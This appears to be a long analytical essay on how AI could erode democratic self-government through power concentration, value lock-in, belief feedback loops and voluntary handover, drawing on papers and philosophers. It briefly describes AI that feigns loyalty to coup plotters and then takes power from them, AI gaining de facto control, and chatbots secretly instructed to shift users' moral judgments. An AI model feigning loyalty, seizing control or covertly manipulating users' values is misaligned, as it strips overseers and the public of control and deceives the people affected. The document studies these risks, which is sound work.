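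When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said the app had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. That lead may have narrowed. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, though monthly and weekly counts aren't directly comparable. Like the adoption figures for firms, these numbers don't show how many decisions people have handed to AI.

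Hadshar notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, and expects access to the best ones to narrow if their abilities become more dangerous or competition weakens. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. It released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards. Two months is a short gap, but it would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

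The American government can use export controls and the conditions it sets when buying AI to influence which models reach the public. This limits what a company can do alone, but it also gives a few officials a say in what everyone else may use. If those officials keep the strongest systems for the government, they become part of the small group that holds the power others have given up.

### Competition, open models and the state

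Power over AI is still fairly dispersed by some measures. Hadshar points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of world output, and no country earns more than about a quarter. Customers can also switch between competing suppliers. If ten companies each serve 100 of the thousand officials, a minister who wants to change what all the officials do must persuade all ten companies. The ten models might still make the same mistakes, so competition protects better against central control than against shared error. It protects less if changing supplier means rebuilding an office's records and retraining its staff.

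Hadshar lists several developments that could keep competition strong. AI might fail to speed up its own improvement, or the speed-up might fade before the leader got far ahead. Letting models think for longer might also bring bigger gains than expensive training, and that would allow more companies to compete at the frontier.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical settings that determine how they behave, give users more independence. An office that runs its own copy can keep using it after the developer stops offering the model, and no outsider can alter that copy through an update. But the office needs someone who can maintain it, and running AI on a large scale still requires advanced chips and data centres, which a few companies dominate. It is also impossible to correct a fault in every copy at once. Spreading the most capable systems widely may also let small groups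 attack power grids or hospitals, which is one reason governments might restrict these systems.

A state can inspect suppliers, fine them or break them up, but it needs its own expertise to do so. The council in Hadshar's scenario failed partly because it relied on the company it was supposed to oversee. The state could also become the small group. A government that took over the leading AI companies would remove their executives' power and give its own leaders much more. The danger would then depend on whether legislatures, courts and voters could still constrain those leaders.

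### A few people or nobody

Like Davidson, several critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think power is more likely to gather in a few people than to be lost by everyone. One points out that companies already work largely for their shareholders, few of whom know what the companies do from day to day, and expects this to continue if AI runs them. The critic assumes that AI won't falsify the information its owners see, that it won't have strong property rights of its own, and that rival powers won't fight an all-out war. The critic accepts that any of these conditions would be difficult to restore if it failed.

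One of the paper's authors replied that AI systems could gain control in practice without formal rights, because competition would push people to let them decide and overseeing them would be hard. The author suspects that many chief executives already don't understand most of what happens in their companies. Another participant suggested that an AI could work through a person who lent it a bank account and a legal identity. In these cases, the owners would have formal authority but little real authority, like the official who approves flood defences without studying them.

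Suppose five executives direct AI systems that make a million decisions a day, and each executive reads 100 of them, so that together they see 0.05 per cent. They could still be in charge, as a legislature can be of a central bank, but only if they have independent information about what the systems do. An executive who has replaced the engineers, auditors and lawyers with AI has to use one AI system to check whether another is following instructions, and the two may share a fault.

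Concentrating power in a small group could end with everyone losing it, including the group. Someone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with enormous power, with few people left to watch it. Forethought warns that a coup using AI that only pretended to be loyal might succeed until the AI took power from the plotters.

The public would no longer govern itself in either case, but its chances of recovery might differ because members of a small group can quarrel, and outsiders can bargain with some of them. Hadshar adds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, because they could lose out to their rivals. They can act on that interest only while their own institutions still have staff, information and AI systems that the leading group doesn't control.

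## How the values of one period could become permanent

Small groups have ruled many societies, but their members quarrelled, grew old and died, and their successors often wanted something different. The argument's fifth premise is that AI could end this turnover, so that whoever or whatever holds power could make its values last.

### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Under its definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might still have ended up adopting many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

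This definition is about what powerful actors will probably do, not what they are able to do. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on whose abilities count, which is hard to settle if someone has created beings that don't want certain changes. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a society whose ruler rashly fixes a first idea of the good from one that settles its values after long reflection and would still listen to a new argument, though only the second still governs itself.

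The philosopher William MacAskill, writing in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), considers this the best available definition but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the most important cases the rulers could change society and never will. It also suggests that nothing changes, although a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. A single event could also shape the long-run future without fixing society in one state. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might later change a great deal, but the long-run future would still depend on which country it was. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have been different, last for much of civilisation's future, and predictably make that future better or worse.

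Both works consider periods of millions of years or more. A much shorter period is enough for the argument about self-government, because if values lasted 300 years, everyone who had ever voted a government out would be dead by the end of that time.

Rulers might deliberately make their values permanent. Values could also become permanent without anyone intending it, if people and AI systems kept repeating one another's views until the alternatives disappeared.

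### A constitution that an AI enforces

To explain how rulers could make their values permanent, MacAskill imagines one dominant power, such as a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force forever. Doing so would take four steps.

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AI the means to enforce it. The AI could run the country itself, or all police and military systems could obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AI, and stop anyone from building systems that don't obey.
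3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, restart the original AI from time to time to check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to decide.

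Storing the copies is the easy part. If each of seven copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given passage, the chance that most of them have that passage wrong is about 1 in 3 million, and anyone who compares the copies can repair the faulty ones. This safeguard does not cover errors that affect every copy at once, as in a global catastrophe.

Even perfect copies of an AI might not keep behaving the same way, because a system that governs has to learn about the world, and what it learns could change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original AI, explain the situation differently to each, and see whether they agree. Copies that know less could supervise those that know more. If some argument kept destabilising the systems, a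 cautious institution could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy or even technological progress. Incoherent values might then last because nobody was free to examine them.

The scheme assumes that developers can give an AI a chosen goal and confirm that the AI has it. Finnveden and colleagues think rulers would need to solve only an easier version of this problem. The AI would need only human-level ability and values close to the rulers' own, and it could be slow and expensive because a dominant power could ban faster rivals. But they are less confident about this step than about storing information or resisting attack, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

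The scheme also assumes that no rival can interfere. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, or one that most of the world's powers agreed to set up and arm. MacAskill adds that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. Countries might also keep their separate values indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. In the past, such advantages were temporary because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches.

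Finnveden and colleagues claim that this kind of stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Rulers wouldn't have to achieve it all at once. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls from one stage to the next. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five stages, or 310 years, and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten, or about 10,000 years, but it will fall eventually. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

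An AI-enforced constitution wouldn't necessarily end self-government. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could allow change only through a few routes, such as democratic votes. This could protect elections from coups, but a dictator could also use the same technology to avoid being voted out.

### Whether history will stay in flux

One objection is that no values have ever been permanent. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or disappeared, so it seems reasonable to expect the same in future. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. This comparison shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. The ball stops because friction slows it, so MacAskill also has to identify something that would slow historical change. The table shows the main past causes of change listed by Finnveden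 and colleagues, and what could remove each.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | One dominant power, or defences that nobody can break |
| Death | Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods after the pharaoh Akhenaten died | AI systems that don't age, or much longer human lives |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | No major inventions left to make, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
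| Rebellion | Soldiers who refuse orders, as in Moscow in 1991 | AI forces and officials that stay loyal |

MacAskill thinks rebellion might disappear even without repression. Most new beings may be AI systems, and their designers could give them preferences that make them sincerely support the regime.

A regime that removes three of these causes could still fall to the fourth, so the reply is only as strong as the least likely item in the last column. We also don't know how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons.

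Finnveden and colleagues also argue that if society has a constant chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is one in 1,000 a year, the cumulative chance is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. This assumes that some states have no exit, whereas the objection is that every state has one. Lasting lock-in would be new, but history can't rule it out, because all past rulers depended on human soldiers, officials and heirs.

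### When people learn from an AI that learns from them

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how beliefs could become fixed without a ruler imposing them. In its model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The people tell the AI their beliefs, the AI combines them and announces the result, and each person combines that result with their own measurements.

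The people mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Its announcement includes what each of them told it earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. They become more confident than they should be and report this confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

Whether the mistake dies out or grows depends on three quantities. *N* is the number of members of the group, including the AI. *λ₁* is the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ₂* is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The threshold is

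(*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂* = 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone's beliefs eventually reach the truth. If it is more than 1, their beliefs are certain to settle on an error.

In a group of 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.09, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. After ten trips, borrowed confidence has shrunk to about an eighth of its original size, and beliefs reach the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the left-hand side is 1.21, borrowed confidence is nearly seven times its original size after ten trips, and beliefs settle on an error. This small increase in trust changes the outcome, even though everyone still trusts the AI far less than themselves.

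Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the early measurements have the most influence on the final belief. In the example with weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply that measurements from the first 50 rounds determine about 99 per cent of that belief, however long people continue to observe afterwards.

The error in this theorem can be small. In the same example, the final belief is typically wrong by only about 3 per cent of the usual error in a single measurement, because 100 people have already taken thousands of measurements by round 50. The harm would be much greater if the early measurements all shared a bias, or if the truth changed later and the group could no longer adjust its belief.

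The threshold is also harder to cross than it looks, because an AI that learns from more people will probably give each of them less weight. With a billion users, lock-in would still follow if the AI gave each person a weight of one in 10 million and users gave the AI a weight of 0.1. But if the AI treats all its users together as one source with a weight of 1, the size of the group no longer matters, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept in a footnote that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows, since a poll of 5 million strangers may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

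The people in the model never speak to one another, consult a second AI or check a fact, and their trust in the AI doesn't fall when it turns out to be wrong. They are also estimating something that has a correct answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population could also converge on harmful moral beliefs, such as support for slavery, but the theorem doesn't cover disagreements about what is right.

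### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with opinions, using a small language model to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four posts from an online debating forum, including one on whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and announced a combined one, and the people revised their own views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. Opinions converged on all four topics and ended near one extreme of the scale. On one topic, the group started in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone held the same view.

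The simulation shows how convergence could happen, but it is weak evidence about people. The same model played every part, the researchers chose the level of trust, and no new facts arrived that could have changed anyone's mind.

The researchers also analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models, recorded over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, especially ideas about morality, politics or religion. Ideas about those three subjects became less varied over time in messages to GPT-4, but more varied in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, variety fell for both models.

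They then looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences on users change gradually. On the main measure, the trend in moral, political and religious ideas turned downwards after all three switches. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

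Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Messages are also an imperfect measure of belief, since people who discover that a model is good at one kind of task may ask it about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. The rise in variety with GPT-3.5-turbo is hard to explain if talking to a chatbot always narrows people's views.

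### The trust trap

A feedback loop can also hold back one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. The people adapt their values to conditions that keep changing, and they also copy their neighbours. Each assistant learns its user's past values and pulls the user back towards them.

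The table applies the paper's formulas to a single user under steady change. It uses the paper's standard settings except for the pull and the updating speed. Distances are in the model's own units.

| Assistant's pull on the user | Assistant's updating speed | How far the user lags behind conditions | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
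| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

In this model, people decide whether to rely on an assistant by how well it matches their present values. In the third row, the user lags three times as far behind as in the second, but the gap between user and assistant is the same, so the user sees no reason to stop relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. With these settings, the user would keep relying on the assistant more than 99 per cent of the time.

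In every row, the user's values still change as fast as conditions do, only later, so the lag isn't lock-in. If conditions change suddenly and then stay the same, people in the model eventually catch up. Closing two-thirds of the gap takes them about 130 steps with the strong, slow assistant in the third row, compared with about 20 without an assistant.

The model comes closer to lock-in when institutions follow public opinion, because people who change slowly then also slow their institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions adjust to opinion as fast as people adjust to conditions, society changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce. With the assistant from the third row, society still changes, but at a seventh of that pace.

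The simulation makes two important simplifications. Nobody is born or dies, so young people never bring in new values. It also assumes that society is always moving in the right direction. If human rights were being eroded, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them. The proposed remedy is an assistant that holds its user to old values less strongly when the user falls behind society. Someone would have to decide what counts as falling behind, which would give them considerable power over other people's values.

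### Experiments on moral judgment

The models assume that AI can change people's values and that the change lasts. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this and got different results.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven participants rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

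| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make judgments stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make judgments more lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The effect on how severely they wanted to punish people was small and inconsistent.

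One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time anyway. The comparison cases can't show how large this tendency was, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as the explanation.

In September, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups discussed another person's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything. The fourth read a fixed text written by AI. Everyone then wrote advice and completed a values questionnaire. They also did both tasks once before this round and once after it,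 with other dilemmas and no AI.

People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the readers did to personal goals, such as achievement, and relatively less to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and all three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, in the same session of about half an hour. The participants' value rankings showed no sign of becoming more alike. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

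The two results are compatible. Teng and colleagues used a chatbot that argued for a particular verdict and then asked about the same cases again, whereas Rahman and colleagues used one that took no side and measured people's general priorities. Together, the results suggest that deliberately using AI to persuade people can have a lasting effect on particular judgments, but that a single ordinary conversation probably has no lasting effect on values. Talking to a chatbot every day might keep renewing a temporary shift, but neither experiment tested this, and two weeks is very short compared with lock-in.

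### From ceded decisions to lasting values

Handing decisions to AI makes it easier for rulers to lock in their values. Once AI systems do the work of police, judges and clerks, a ruler who wants to make a constitution permanent only has to change the systems' goals, and doesn't need to win over people who might refuse.

Handing decisions to AI can also fix values without anyone choosing to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on how large language models handle unclear concepts, describes "interpretive lock-in", in which an early reading of an ambiguous idea hardens into the default. Suppose the law requires rented homes to be "fit to live in", and the AI system that inspects them treats a certain level of damp as acceptable. Builders and landlords adapt to that level, budgets are based on it, and changing it later becomes expensive. Human inspectors would have disagreed with one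 another, which would have kept the question open.

Designers may also leave out values that people come to care about later. Sahoo argues that an AI system built in 2026 might give too little weight to the interests of digital minds, and that by the time people recognised the mistake in 2050, governments might depend on the system too heavily to change it. The argument is theoretical and holds only if the system has become too difficult to modify.

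At present, handing decisions to AI often doesn't make one period's values permanent. AI companies release new models several times a year, and each may interpret the same law differently. An office that accepts every update has handed over its decisions without fixing the values behind them.

People might also abandon an AI whose values don't change. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that limits what its users can do, so that others can trust them to cooperate. This encourages people who will cooperate if others do, but selfish people benefit even more. Over time, selfish people make up a growing share of the population, and eventually nobody uses the AI. The result can be different if people can refuse to deal with one another. People living under an AI-enforced constitution couldn't escape the AI's values this way, because they couldn't stop using it.

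Values could become permanent even if the public never handed any decisions to AI. For example, a dominant power could build an AI to enforce its constitution. Handing over decisions also wouldn't necessarily make any values permanent. If everyone gradually lost power, there might be no ruler left to make any values permanent, and rival AI systems might keep changing their aims as they competed, while people had no say.

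That last case shows that the fifth premise is stronger than the argument requires. A people could permanently lose its self-government under rulers or systems whose values kept changing, as long as none of the changes gave power back to the people.

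## Whether a people may choose to be governed by AI

Suppose a country holds a free and fair referendum on handing its government to an AI system. The system would set taxes, write laws and run the courts and hospitals better than any parliament could. Seventy per cent of voters say yes, and under the terms of the vote, the decision can never be reversed. According to the argument's sixth premise, the country's people suffer a grave loss even if every later decision is good. The example assumes good decisions to separate this claim from the worry that the AI might rule badly.

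The verdict may depend on the terms of the vote. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others.

| Change to the vote | What it improves | What problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can undo it | They can correct a mistake | They may forget how to govern, which makes undoing it harder |
| Everyone votes yes | Nobody gets a ruler they voted against | Voters may change their minds, and their children never voted |
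| Each generation votes again | Children can refuse when they grow up | The outvoted still get a ruler they didn't want |
| The AI explains how it decides | Citizens can tell whether it keeps to its terms | They can't act on what they learn |

### The case that nothing important is lost

People disagree about what makes a government's decisions legitimate, that is, rightly binding on everyone. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), a paper on government by algorithm, describes the main positions. Pure instrumentalists judge by results alone, while pure proceduralists look only at how a government decides, for example at whether the people affected can understand the process and take part. Danaher prefers a mixture, because either pure view can justify things that few people would accept. Pure instrumentalism would allow a court to treat witnesses cruelly whenever that made its verdicts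 more accurate, and under pure proceduralism a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to disaster.

A pure instrumentalist would argue for the referendum on the grounds that government is a tool for making people's lives go well, and the AI does this better than parliament. On this view, each citizen also gives up very little, since one vote among millions almost never decides anything.

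This argument supports rule by AI much better than it supports making that rule permanent. Suppose the AI saves 5,000 lives a year compared with parliament. If citizens could dismiss it, they would sometimes do so by mistake. If they wrongly went without it in one year out of 20, an average of 250 more people would die each year. Without that power, they would be stuck with any hidden fault, and even a 1 per cent chance of a fault that killed 30,000 people a year would mean 300 deaths a year on average. With these figures, the power to dismiss the AI saves lives unless the chance of such a fault is below about 0.8 per cent, provided citizens would notice the fault and act quickly. So an instrumentalist who isn't certain how the AI will behave in future has reason to vote against making its rule permanent.

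A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from a point of view that gives equal weight to everyone's interests. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, and few people regret it. Most other people gained, and aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, because total wealth was growing. Similarly, people could live off their property, as pensioners do, and trade with AI systems that had different aims. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. The critic thinks a moral boundary between biological and silicon minds is arbitrary, and that one between minds that can feel and minds that can't is much easier to defend.

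Nobody knows whether AI systems have such interests. Other participants in the discussion asked what people could offer AI systems in trade. They also asked how human laws could bind far more capable systems, since chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept people out of their forests. The critic answered that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law still protects individuals. But the people who uphold those laws also need their protection, and AI systems might not.

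The comparison with aristocrats is also incomplete, because they lost their privileges when democracy replaced their rule but could vote alongside everyone else. The citizens in the referendum keep no share in government. If AI systems do have interests that count, that is a reason to protect those interests and perhaps to give the systems a say, but not to deny people one.

### Whether a people can give itself away

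Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot give away its sovereignty. In the chapter *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, he reasons that a people exists as a political body only while its own common will directs the state, and that nobody can commit today to wanting whatever someone else wants tomorrow. A people can therefore agree with a ruler's present decision, but if it promises simply to obey, it accepts a master and is no longer a political body.

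This objection mostly doesn't apply to a vote that the people can revoke. Rousseau describes rulers as officials whom the people employ and whose power they can "limit, modify or recover at pleasure". He also says that rulers' commands can count as the people's will, as long as the people are free to oppose them and choose not to.

Even a unanimous vote would not justify a permanent handover to AI. Rousseau holds that a people can't bind itself by any fundamental law, because it would be making a contract with itself. A majority vote is an even weaker justification, because majority rule is a convention that everyone must first have accepted. Rousseau sees no reason why a hundred people who want a master may choose one for ten who don't. Parents also have no right to give away their children's liberty, so an absolute government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject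 it, and then it would no longer be absolute.

A supporter of the referendum can reply that people often bind their future selves, through mortgages, treaties and constitutions that are hard to amend. Some of Rousseau's reasons for distrusting kings also don't apply to AI. He thought any one ruler's will tends to be partial, so it could match the common good for long only by chance, but an AI might be designed to match it. He mocked the idea that a people gains anything by selling itself to a king, since kings live off their subjects, but an AI could support its citizens. The objection to permanence is harder to answer, because a country can amend its constitution or withdraw from a treaty, while the referendum leaves nobody able to change the arrangement.

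John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion in *On Liberty* (1859) without relying on a common will. He argued that the law is right to refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." We normally let people make their own choices because we respect their liberty, and because a voluntary choice is evidence that the arrangement suits them, or at least that they can bear it. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so his staying doesn't show that he still accepts the arrangement. Respect for liberty also can't be a reason to enforce a contract that abolishes it.

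The same reasoning applies to the referendum. Each year that citizens keep the AI is some evidence that they still accept it, but only if they could dismiss it.

One objection to the comparison with slavery is that a slave loses control of nearly everything, whereas these citizens might marry, work and worship more freely than they do now. Mill also accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to limits on their freedom. His argument is therefore weaker against an AI that only sets taxes than against one that could make decisions about any part of life. But he doubted that any agreement, except one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from.

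### Living under a kind ruler

Some critics object to rule by AI even if it treats everyone well. In *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville feared that democracies might develop a mild despotism that could keep some outward forms of liberty. The chapter *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear* describes an "immense and tutelary power" that stands above citizens who care about little beyond their families and friends, and looks after their pleasures and future. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power tries to keep citizens in permanent childhood.

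This argument against the referendum has three premises: people develop judgment about shared problems by dealing with them, a ruler that settles everything gives them no chance to do so, and a life without such judgment is worse even if it is pleasant. Mill defends the first premise. He argued that citizens should do some things themselves even if officials would do them better, because people learn to manage shared interests by taking part in juries, local councils and voluntary associations.

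Without these habits, Mill thought, a people can neither run a free constitution nor keep one. Making the vote revocable doesn't solve this, because the right to dismiss an AI does little good if nobody else can govern. Mill's example was Russia, where the tsar could send any official to Siberia but couldn't govern without the officials or against their will. Even after a revolution, he wrote, new rulers in such a country give their orders to the same bureaucracy, because nobody else can do its work.

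A defender of the AI can answer that people also develop judgment by raising children, running clubs and doing science, and might have more time for these. Many citizens today have never sat on a jury or a council. These points are a good reply to the claim that people would become childish in general, but they don't show that people would still know how to run a country.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to the relationship itself, whatever it does to people's abilities. Like Bales, Sparrow relies on Pettit's view that being able to control people arbitrarily is enough to dominate them, even with kind intentions. Control is arbitrary when the people affected can't effectively contest it. Sparrow compares people under a benevolent superintelligent AI to pets, which run and play only as long as their kind owners let them. A guarantee that the AI would never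 want to harm anyone wouldn't be enough for Sparrow, because the AI could still do so if it wanted to.

On this view, the permanent vote makes everyone unfree, including those who voted for it, but the revocable vote does not necessarily do so if citizens could really overrule or remove the AI.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in ways they couldn't control. Luck imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations. An AI that can't act against people's interests lets the attack happen, while one that can prevents it. The second future is better, so Luck concludes that people should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could rightly stop them. Few people think parents should lose the similar power they have over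 their children.

The example of the aliens shows that someone should stop people from attacking others, but not that anyone should run those people's own affairs. Parents' power also fades as their children grow up. Luck accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, and isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. A country that votes for permanent rule by AI has to be confident of this in advance.

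### Explanations that citizens can check

The referendum might seem more acceptable if the AI explained itself. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) argues that people must be able to understand how they are governed (the publicity requirement) because power over them threatens their liberty, their equality with those who hold it, and the community's control of its shared life. Good results don't remove these objections. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have a right to their position, which they get when the community authorises them democratically.

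Authorising a government without knowing what it does is like giving uninformed consent, so competent citizens must be able to find out whether it is keeping to its terms. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer process to choose 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. None of the constables can prove their authority, so the town has failed to give them any. Similarly, a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

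Citizens need to know which rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and which people are responsible for it, but they don't need to follow its mathematics. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) emphasises Lazar's view that those in power owe these explanations to the whole community, not just to the person affected. Lazar distinguishes a justification, which gives the reasons a decision was right, from an explanation, which also describes how it came about. A language model can easily produce a justification without an explanation, so an AI that wrote a persuasive defence of every decision wouldn't satisfy the requirement.

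The main objection to this view comes from medicine, where most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually share aims with their doctors and have good reason to trust them. Government often lacks these safeguards. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

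This answer is convincing for real governments, but the referendum example assumes that the AI's decisions are good. Lazar would object even then, because he thinks people have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply for being a dictator. An instrumentalist would see no such reason, and learning more about how well the AI governs could not settle that disagreement.

### Rule by experts and rule by AI

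Most of these objections also apply to rule by human experts. Danaher discusses an argument for such rule that the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist it:

1. There are standards, independent of the procedure, for judging whether a political decision is good.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing what meets those standards.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.

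Estlund objects to the conclusion because a government must justify itself with reasons that the people it governs can understand and accept. Experts may be unable to state their reasons or make them clear to anyone else.

Danaher makes a parallel argument that growing reliance on AI threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and algorithms leave less room for both. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever space is free. Workers know what the system is for but can't find anything without it. Knowing the purpose may be enough in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks citizens should be able to examine, for instance, the factors that lead a tax system to select someone for an audit.

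AI is harder to question than a human expert because companies and governments often keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that no person wrote, and each program interacts with so many others that even its designers may not understand the whole. The law could permit only systems that trained reviewers can understand, but citizens would then depend on the reviewers, which would again be rule by experts. Danaher also doubts that personal AI assistants would solve the problem. When he wrote, the best human-computer chess teams didn't have the strongest human players, who tended to overrule the computer too often. Citizens might likewise get the best results by deferring to their assistants, and so understand no more than before.

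Human experts also live under the laws they help to make and need other people's cooperation, which are reasons to trust them more than an AI. But they have careers, friends and prejudices. Danaher considers Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions could protect minorities from biased officials, and that privileged people may dislike automation for this reason. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because designers can build their own biases into a system, but accepts that careful designers could reduce them. Danaher therefore thinks simply abolishing such systems would lose real benefits, including gains in fairness. In a later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that government by algorithm can free people as well as enslave them.

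### When human rule costs lives

If the AI would save 5,000 lives a year, a country that keeps its parliament lets that many people die each year who could have lived. Lazar accepts that a good enough result could justify overriding the democratic objections, but only if a less objectionable method could not achieve something comparable, and even then there would still be something to regret.

That condition matters because the choice is rarely between permanent rule by AI and no AI at all. The Swedish screening trial, for example, used AI support without taking away anyone's vote. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 lives depend on better medical screening, ambulance dispatch and road design, where officials can measure the results and overrule the system. Another 900 depend on letting the AI set budgets, under a law that parliament can repeal. The last 100 depend on taking away parliament's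 power to interfere. Ending self-government would then save only 100 of the 5,000 lives each year.

The country would still have to decide about the other 100. Societies already accept some deaths for the sake of freedom, for example by letting people climb mountains and drink alcohol, but these are largely risks that adults take for themselves. Mill held that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns, but not when they act for someone else, and he applied this to parents' power over their children. If the 100 were adults who had knowingly voted to keep parliament, their choice would count for a lot. But if they were children, or members of a minority that had voted for the AI, the majority would be letting other people die to protect its own share in government.

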